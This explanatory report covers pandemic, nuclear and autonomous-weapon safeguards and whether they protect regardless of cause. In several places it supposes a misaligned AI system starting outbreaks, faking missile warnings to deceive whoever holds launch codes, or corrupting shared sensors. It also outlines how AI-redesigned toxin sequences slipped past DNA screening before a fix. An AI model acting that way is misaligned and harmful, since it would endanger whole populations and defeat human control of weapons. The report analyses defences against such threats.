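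A *vaccine platform* is a production method that stays mostly the same from one vaccine to the next. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions for making part of a pathogen, and developers can start on a new vaccine by changing those instructions.

How well these four measures work depends on the pathogen's biology, though not on its origin. Clean air does little against a disease spread by mosquitoes or dirty water, and four decades of research have not produced an approved HIV vaccine.

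| Measure | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protective equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad genetic sequencing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fast vaccine platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Only if the work began with an order | Only if the attack began with an order |
| Laboratory safety rules | No | Yes | Slightly, by making theft harder |
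| Monitoring of farms and animal markets | Yes | No | No |

A person or a misaligned AI system could carry out a deliberate release, and the table would be the same in either case.

### Why the same defence can stop one outbreak and not another

Epidemiologists write the number of people each case infects, on average, as *R*. If *R*₀ is the number when nobody takes precautions, and precautions cut transmission by a fraction *c*, then

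*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c*)

An outbreak shrinks if *R*, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1, and grows if it is above 1. Suppose each case would infect 3 others, and clean air, respirators and other measures cut transmission by 70%. Then *R* is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If each case would infect 6 others, the same measures leave *R* at 1.8 and the outbreak grows. Starting from 1,000 cases and ignoring immunity, the first outbreak would have about 350 new cases in the tenth round of infections, and the second about 357,000.

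To stop an outbreak, defences have to cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/*R*₀, which is 67% when *R*₀ is 3 and 83% when it is 6. Several measures can achieve this together. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 40%, and respirators and early isolation each cut what remains by 30%, the fraction left is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.29, which is low enough to stop a disease with an *R*₀ of 3. A fourth measure that cut the remainder by 45% would be barely enough to stop one with an *R*₀ of 6.

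As on a power grid, an adversary can look for whatever the defences handle worst. Suppose, for illustration, that the faster disease accounts for one natural outbreak in ten and that an attacker obtains it half the time. If every outbreak that keeps growing counts as getting through, the same defences have a pass-through probability of 0.1 for natural outbreaks and 0.5 for attacks.

An adversary could also start outbreaks in several places at once. Isolating people early takes staff to find each case and its contacts. If simultaneous outbreaks overwhelmed those staff and the cut in transmission fell from 70% to 60%, even the slower disease would have an *R* of 1.2 and cases would grow. Natural pandemics reach many cities too, but they usually start in one place, which gives the others some warning. An adversary who fails can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of getting past the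 defences, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts did so would be 41%.

Costs may also favour the attacker. RAND (2024) cites an estimate that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. This comparison slightly overstates the defender's disadvantage, because clean air and respirators help against many diseases and a vaccine platform spreads some of its cost over many vaccines.

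Pathogen defences don't protect equally against every cause, but they can still help a great deal by slowing an outbreak they fail to stop. With an *R* of 6, an outbreak grows from 1,000 new cases per round of infection to a million in about four rounds. With an *R* of 1.8, it takes about twelve. If each round lasts five days, that is about two months instead of less than three weeks, which leaves more time to make a vaccine and prepare hospitals.

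### COVID-19

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The first volunteers received Moderna's experimental vaccine in mid-March, and regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by the end of the year. The developers needed the sequence but didn't have to know where the virus came from, which people still dispute almost seven years later.

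In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a group of 27 scientists to investigate the origin of SARS-CoV-2. According to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence To Unearth Origin Of SARS-CoV-2* (2026), they considered four explanations, including infected animals and a laboratory-related accident. The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent the next pandemic* (2025) quotes their conclusion that an animal origin is "currently considered the best supported hypothesis". But when WHO (2025) released their report, it said that much of the necessary information was missing, and its director-general did not rule out any explanation. ETV Bharat reports that China has not supplied crucial details about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets or safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

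Twenty-three of the scientists restated their position in *Nature* in February 2026, writing that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they couldn't be certain (Venter et al., 2026, *COVID's origins*). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objects that any conclusion is premature when so much information is missing. In *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, he points out that the group drew on published papers but never received the records that might reveal a laboratory accident. This is a fair criticism of any argument that rests on a lack of evidence for a leak. It has less force against the positive evidence for an animal origin, such as closely related viruses in bats, though those viruses don't show how the virus reached people.

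The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel* reports that the WHO asked Washington for the intelligence behind this claim and had received nothing by February 2026.

Knowing where the virus came from would not have changed the vaccine, but it matters a great deal for preventing the next pandemic. If the virus came from a market, the lesson is to monitor farms and restrict the trade in live wild animals. If it came from a laboratory, the lesson is to contain experiments better and perhaps forbid some of them.

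Governments can act on both possibilities, and they have good reason to, since the SARS virus, a relative of the COVID-19 virus, came from animals in 2002 and later infected workers in several laboratories. But the precautions are expensive, and a government that is sure of one explanation may neglect the other. In July 2026 the United States prohibited federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions with federal life-science funding must now check all their life-science projects against the new criteria, including those that nobody had considered risky. The policy may well prevent a laboratory accident, but it would not address a virus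 on a fur farm.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory complex in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials concealed the cause by blaming contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the complex.

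More people probably died because of the secrecy. Antibiotics work best against inhaled anthrax if people take them before they fall ill, and some of the victims fell ill weeks after the leak. If the military had immediately told the city's doctors which district the spores had blown across, the doctors could have offered antibiotics to everyone there. Instead, the doctors learned from autopsies that it was anthrax, and officials warned the public about meat. It is impossible to know how many more people would have survived, because doctors did treat patients with antibiotics and the city later ran a vaccination campaign.

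The doctors needed to know that the spores had travelled through the air, when, and in which direction, but not who was responsible or whether the release was accidental. This is a harder case than COVID-19 because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Cutting transmission between people would have achieved almost nothing, so the best defence was to find the people exposed to the original release.

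The false explanation also did longer-lasting harm. The leak was evidence that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which it had signed. Several Western scientists found the story about meat plausible, and the secret weapons programme continued through the 1980s. Scientists elsewhere also lost the chance to learn from the accident while it was recent.

### Screening orders for DNA

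Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which make it to match a sequence the customer sends. To *screen* an order, a supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a worrying match, its staff check the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as protection against accidents as well as deliberate misuse, since an honest researcher may order something more dangerous than they realise. Screening would apply equally to an AI agent that placed an order by itself, but it can't stop someone from collecting a virus from an animal or stealing one from a freezer.

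DNA suppliers have mostly screened orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, calls this "largely an honor system". He explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a careful company can lose business to one that doesn't screen. Perhaps that is why suppliers have asked for regulation, which few industries do.

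On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the policy. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the US standards agency, NIST, has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that approved software hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

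Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money are exempt, and bills to cover them are still before Congress. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises what several biosecurity experts told *Science* about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines don't apply to the many already in use. She thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made.

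Outside the United States, Britain has only voluntary guidance and a New Zealand bill has stalled, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The European Union is considering compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30–40% of the world's purchases. They think American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to those buyers. The November policy will cover fewer orders than that because it leaves out private buyers. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and no national screening policy, although some of its largest companies screen voluntarily. A customer whom one supplier turns away may try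 another, which is a case of displacement.

Screening must also detect dangerous sequences, and AI has made this harder. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. In The Paraphrase Project, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used freely available AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins while trying to preserve their function. They designed the proteins on computers but did not make them. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the first experiment produced thousands of versions of one toxin, most of which might have got past suppliers' screening.

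The Microsoft team then spent ten months updating the software with screening specialists and DNA companies. The updates greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work, and DNA companies around the world received them before the team published its results in *Science* in October 2025.

Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, thought the danger was serious but noted, as the researchers do, that nobody had checked whether people could produce the redesigned proteins. He told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. A toxin also harms only the people it reaches, because it doesn't multiply as a virus does. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about weaknesses in screening than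 about pandemics.

The update is encouraging because it was quick and didn't require anyone to know who might exploit the gap. But it improved recognition of altered versions of proteins already on a list. A dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list is harder to recognise, and *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for judging sequences by what they would do rather than what they look like.

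### How much AI adds to the danger

In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which people planned a biological attack on paper, some with language models and some without. Judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but those models are now far out of date. By June 2026, AI systems were outperforming virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

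Good answers from AI don't give a beginner practical skill or a working laboratory. Anyone hoping to develop a weapon with AI's help still faced many hurdles, according to a July 2026 article by Matt Field of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. But one of the experts he spoke to expected the situation to be much riskier within a year unless somebody intervened.

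AI has also become better at designing organisms. In April 2025 the US National Academies judged that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. Five months later, researchers published the first working genomes that AI had generated in full. *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-designed pathogens, explains that these genomes were for a virus that infects bacteria and closely resembled natural ones, so existing screening could still recognise them. They show how quickly an expert judgement can go out of date, but they are not evidence that AI can design a human pandemic virus.

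The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks these advances make it unwise to rely on alignment. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the destructive knowledge itself, because people can cheaply strip the safeguards from models whose weights are public. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost everything.) This seems to support defences outside the model, and Nielsen calls screening, policing and similar protections the best reply to his worries. He expects them to work well in the short term, but doubts that they could keep up if AI very suddenly made some cheap and catastrophic technology available. The transmission example gives this doubt some support, since a defence that comfortably stops one disease can fail against another that is only twice as infectious.

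### The Viral Uplift exercise

RAND has also tested how American officials might respond to a pandemic that AI helped to cause. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise called Viral Uplift, with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus that somebody generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The scenario combines misuse and accident, as a real event might.

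The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This gives some support to protection that works whatever the cause, because surveillance that finds an accidental release early would also find a natural outbreak or an attack. But this priority reflects what participants thought was needed, and it does not show whether surveillance would have contained the virus. All ten groups also faced the same scenario, so its details may have partly shaped their preferences.

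The participants' other recommendations depended much more on what they believed about the cause. Shenk and colleagues found that these recommendations consistently depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely increased it, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the groups that might misuse them. Participants also had to decide what would justify escalation against another country. Hospitals could have started treating patients without answering any of these questions, but a government that mistook the accidental release for an attack might have retaliated against a country that had not attacked it.

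## Nuclear and other military systems: locks, alarms and authorised orders

Since the 1950s, engineers have tried to stop nuclear weapons from exploding if the aircraft carrying them crashes, a thief steals one or a crew member decides to start a war, while making sure they still work when the head of government orders their use. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders call this the "always/never rule", meaning a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate otherwise.

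The requirement that nuclear weapons always fire when authorised makes them unusual among endpoints. Nobody needs a power grid that can black out a country on command, but a nuclear weapon that no one could fire would not deter anyone. Every safeguard therefore has to allow an authorised launch, even though it would be catastrophic.

### Safe against a fire, locked against a thief

A nuclear weapon uses ordinary explosive to squeeze its nuclear material evenly from all sides. A bullet, a fire or a fall might set off that explosive at a single point. Crawford (2023) explains that in a *one-point safe* weapon, the lopsided blast tears the device apart before a nuclear explosion can develop. Under the American standard, the chance that a detonation at one point produces a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The ordinary explosive can still scatter plutonium.

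Other parts protect the weapon's electrical system. A barrier keeps stray energy away from the firing circuit, and a gate in the barrier opens only for a signal pattern that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Because a fire could destroy the barrier, designers also include a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the barrier does. These measures work for any accident that produces enough heat, shock or stray current, much as a relay on a power grid responds to high current from any source.

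They do little to stop a person who has the weapon and knows how to use it. To stop such a person, many American weapons have *coded locks* (officially "permissive action links"), which prevent arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Crawford describes how such protection moved inside the weapon. When crews stored key parts separately, they could keep them in a vault that took two people to open. Once weapons came sealed and fully assembled, the vault no longer helped, but designers could build security into the weapon itself.

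The *two-person rule* requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule mainly defends against misuse by an insider, though a second person can also catch an honest mistake.

| Safeguard | Fire, crash or lightning | Thief or rogue crew member | AI system that can send commands but has no codes | Authorised order based on false information |
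|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | Yes | No | No | No |
| Barrier and signal gate | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| Coded lock | Slightly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-person rule | Only by catching mistakes | Yes, unless both conspire | Only where a person has to act | No |

The US Department of Defense treats accidents and deliberate unauthorised use as separate categories and uses mostly different equipment for each. So the longest-running attempt to harden an endpoint relies on several protections, each designed for a particular cause, rather than one that works equally well against every cause.

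Together these safeguards have a good record. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, notes that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorisation, despite numerous accidents and close calls. Some of the accidents were severe. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that the Soviet Union lost three submarines at sea with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. In 1977 a missile exploded while a crew was loading it onto another submarine, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water. This record is strong evidence that the safeguards prevent accidental detonation, but weaker evidence that the locks prevent unauthorised use, because few people outside the armed forces know how often anybody has tried to get past them.

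### Three false alarms

A lock can check that an order is authorised, but not that the reason for it is true. If a president orders a launch because a screen shows missiles that don't exist, the codes will be genuine and the crews will be right to accept them. A person or an AI system trying to start a nuclear war might therefore find it easier to deceive whoever holds the codes than to steal the codes. Nobody is known to have tried this, but faulty equipment has come close to causing a launch this way.

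On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed an all-out Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the pattern as unmistakable, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and missile bases. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Software for testing the computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, had somehow fed a simulated attack to the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault.

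The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account of that night by Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, and then rang back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter, who would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Then the aide called a third time, because the other warning systems showed no launches. (Kimball (2019) dates the call to a later false alarm, in June 1980.)

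The alarms of 1980 came from a small computer that relayed NORAD's warnings to other command centres. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, explains that the computer should have sent a row of zeros when there was nothing to report, but it began inserting 2s at random. On 3 June the bomber command's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes the command had ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's own display stayed clear because its data arrived by another route. NORAD staff could see that no radar or satellite had detected anything, and the bomber alert ended after 33 minutes. Engineers installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same error three days later.

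On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated several missile launches from the United States, probably because clouds had reflected sunlight into a sensor, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he did so because a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing.

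Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely even without Petrov, whom people often credit with saving the world. Several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm. Even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued a *preliminary command*, which only makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing.

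### Separate sensors, time and doubt

In 1979 and 1980, the quickest way to expose the false alarms was to check sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer. A rough calculation shows how much independent sensors can help. Suppose two warning systems each produce one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the faults are unrelated, both systems will give a false alarm at the same time about once in 26,000 years. But if one false alarm in a hundred comes from a computer that feeds both systems, both will falsely report an attack about once a century.

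An intruder in that shared computer, or an AI system that ran it, could make them agree at any time. Separate sensors defend against deception as well as accidents only if nobody can corrupt them all from one place. The Soviet Union seems to have learned part of this lesson. Peace Magazine reports that in the year after Petrov's alarm it apparently began keeping a satellite in a different orbit to see the American missile fields from two very different angles.

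Sometimes there is very little time to check whether an alarm is real. During another false alarm of the period, about a missile from a submarine off Oregon, Brzezinski's aide William Odom wondered what to do with his "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

Soviet planners had gained time by preparing to retaliate after an attack instead of firing before the first missile landed. This meant accepting terrible losses. Podvig cites a Soviet document based on the assumption that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that is confident it can retaliate later has less reason to act on a warning it can't confirm, whether the warning comes from sunlight, a hacker or a misaligned AI. Of the nuclear safeguards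 described here, this comes closest to protecting against false warnings regardless of their cause. It doesn't cover a real explosion of unknown origin, where the problem is identifying who was responsible.

Neither country has consistently relied on waiting. According to the National Security Archive, nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thinks that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans came to include launching while an attack was still under way. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of aircraft and other missiles. Podvig suspects that these statements may be partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the older procedure remains largely in place.

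The case for human doubt rests on more than Petrov. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one put its unit on alert, because staff at the others recognised the order as a mistake. Soviet officers knew their equipment was unreliable, so they discounted its signals. A better warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but people might be more likely to believe those that remained. Brown worried instead that people would ignore a real attack after several false alarms.

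Doubt probably works better against accidents than against deception. Petrov noticed that five missiles made no sense as an attack, but anyone faking an attack would know to show hundreds. The 1979 alarm was convincing because it came from a simulation designed to look like a real attack, so checking whether the attack looked plausible would not have exposed the error.

Even cautious reactions carried some risk. The American bomber command started its bombers' engines on ambiguous data because this protected the aircraft and was easy to reverse. But Soviet officers might have detected the preparations and raised their own alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official could not promise that it wouldn't happen and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

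Brown told Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, replied that the same alarms could have ended much worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. Podvig has good evidence that the Soviet alarm of 1983 was several steps away from war, but that doesn't establish how dangerous false alarms are in general. If each of ten false alarms had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, all ten would still pass harmlessly about 90% of the time. The record therefore shows that the danger from a typical alarm was not high, but not that the danger was as low as one in a million.

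### Weapons by the thousand

If a faulty order like the one in the mid-1970s went to thirty groups of armed drones instead of thirty staffed command centres, all thirty might obey it. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, already exist in limited forms. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out that dozens of countries have for years protected ships with guns that can automatically fire at incoming missiles.

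Maas and his co-authors set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it soon, because producing enough of them would be harder and more expensive than using existing weapons of mass destruction. Drone production has since grown enormously, especially in the war in Ukraine, so production is now less of an obstacle. Their conclusion that combining AI with nuclear weapons is the greater danger has held up better. Autonomous weapons could also add to that danger indirectly, for instance by mistakenly sinking another country's missile submarine.

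Some nuclear safeguards have close equivalents for drones. Many nuclear warheads can't arm until they sense motion typical of a real flight, such as launch acceleration. A drone could have a *geographic limit*, a separate circuit that keeps its warhead unarmed outside a permitted area. If the targeting software can't alter that circuit, the limit will work against a programming fault, a hijacker or a misaligned AI system. But the circuit needs location data, and armies routinely jam or fake satellite navigation signals. A timer that disarms the weapon after an hour is cruder but harder to fool. Neither safeguard protects civilians inside the permitted area.

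*Authentication* also carries over well to drones. Commanders can attach a digital signature to each order, and the drone can reject any order without a valid one. With the usual kind of signature, an enemy who captures a drone learns how to check orders but not how to forge them. Signatures protect against outsiders but, like nuclear launch codes, they don't protect against a genuine commander who has bad information or an AI system that the army has authorised to sign orders.

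*Recall* ought to be easier for a drone than for a ballistic missile, which can't come back once launched. But a recall order has to arrive by radio, and armies want autonomous drones partly because the enemy jams their radios. Designers could instead make each weapon shut down unless it regularly receives fresh permission to continue. The enemy could then disable a whole fleet by jamming it, so an army at war will be tempted to leave this feature out. Nuclear designers face the same conflict between "always" and "never", but not for weapons in daily use against an enemy who is trying to interfere with them.

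The two-person rule doesn't carry over to cheap drones, because a country can afford two vetted people for every nuclear weapon that needs handling but not for each of 100,000 drones. Guards, vaults and built-in mechanisms that destroy a weapon's critical parts when somebody tampers with it would also cost too much for most of these drones.

The one-in-a-million standards for nuclear weapons do not carry over to drones either. If 10,000 drones each flew one mission a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous fault per mission would still produce a fault every 100 days on average. A one-in-a-thousand chance would produce ten a day. Demonstrating the stricter standard by testing alone would take about three million missions without a dangerous fault. Nuclear engineers can rely partly on physics, since they know roughly how hot a fire gets and which part will melt first. Drone engineers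 have no comparable way to work out every situation in which image-recognition software will mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

Single faults of this kind would kill people but would not cause a catastrophe. The larger danger is that one bad update or stolen signing key could affect thousands of drones at once because they run the same software, just as a faulty update affected millions of office computers in July 2024. A useful safeguard, though one with no exact nuclear counterpart, would be a fixed limit on how many weapons a single order or update can reach before people check the results.

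No treaty on autonomous weapons requires any of this. In November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. The committee wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus.

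### Promises of human control

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons, at least in words. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, in a political statement and not a treaty, on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

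In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six of the nine nuclear-armed countries among those that voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of these had made the 2022 promise, so a vote against the resolution doesn't necessarily mean that a government wants machines to decide. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

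The steps taken in 2026 were mostly statements too:

- In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) recalls.
- In October, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).
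- On 19 November, President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
- On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

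The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Biden–Xi statement in that it covers conventional forces, but it is also vaguer. Bessent's remarks did not mention nuclear weapons or define "major", and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

If governments kept these promises, the clearest benefit would be ruling out fully automatic retaliation. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a mode in which a reserve command post would automatically order a launch once it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never ran that way. If a person has to give the order, that person may doubt a false alarm, whatever caused it.

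A promise about the final decision does not cover the steps before it. In 1979 Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, until he heard that the other warning systems showed no launches. If one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, a president could be in full control of the decision but have no separate evidence to check that assessment against. The 2022 wording is better on this point, since "informing" covers the warning data. Speakers at a UN forum also feared that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time in a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

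The promises are also hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer is weighing the evidence or just approving whatever the software recommends. And human control doesn't prevent a nuclear war if the person in control wants one.

Practical ways to check a warning could reduce the risk more than another declaration would. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A government that saw an unexplained launch could then ask the other about it, which would help with both software faults and forged warnings. The message would still have to reach the operators monitoring for launches. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket from Norway and apparently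 raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators.

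## Attackers who change their target when one is hardened

A person or an AI system with a goal can look for the weakest point in a system, whereas accidents don't. The argument for hardening endpoints depends on attackers not switching to another route to disaster when one is blocked. Researchers have spent decades studying how terrorists respond to better security, and their most familiar case is the airport metal detector.

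### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors from January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes) reports that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976. Courts had also begun to impose sentences averaging almost 30 years, so the detectors may not explain the whole decline. But *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), which analysed the timing of hijackings, found that new attempts became less likely once passengers had to pass detectors and police at checkpoints.

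*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines how policies against one kind of attack affected the number of other kinds. It uses quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a *vector autoregression*, a statistical model that predicts the number of each kind of attack from the earlier numbers of every kind. It also estimates how much each count changed when a new policy began. If kidnappings rose by more than the earlier numbers would predict, the policy was a plausible reason.

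One study found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and *barricade missions*, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. It also found that fortifying American embassies led to fewer barricade missions and more assassinations in the long run.

Terrorists can easily substitute hijacking and kidnapping for each other because both can bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and a lot of publicity. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did, so some of the shift to kidnapping made matters worse. Some hijackers also got around the metal detectors, and hijackings rose again for a few years from 1978.

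It is much harder to say whether the detectors reduced terrorism overall. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with even moderate rigour. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, their combined results from five analyses showed that better airport security led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The net change was not statistically significant.

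That result is consistent with complete displacement, but also with a moderate fall or rise in the total. Four of the five analyses used data from the same two decades, so they don't confirm each other as much as five separate studies would. Counting incidents also gives the hijacking of a full airliner the same weight as the murder of one diplomat.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied the same event but followed only groups that had attacked aviation before 1973. They found both displacement and its opposite, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*, where attacks that the measure wasn't designed to stop also become less common. They note that displacement is "far from inevitable" in studies of ordinary crime.

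### How to divide a limited budget

If an attacker can see which targets are well protected, a defender should account for this before spending anything. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models the problem as a game in which the defender divides a budget between several sites and the attacker then chooses where to strike. In the simplest version, money spent on one site does not protect the others.

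The defender's best strategy is to make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible. The defender spends on the most attractive site until it is no more attractive than the second, then on both until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), Powell proved that in a game of this kind the defender always has one best allocation and gains nothing by randomising.

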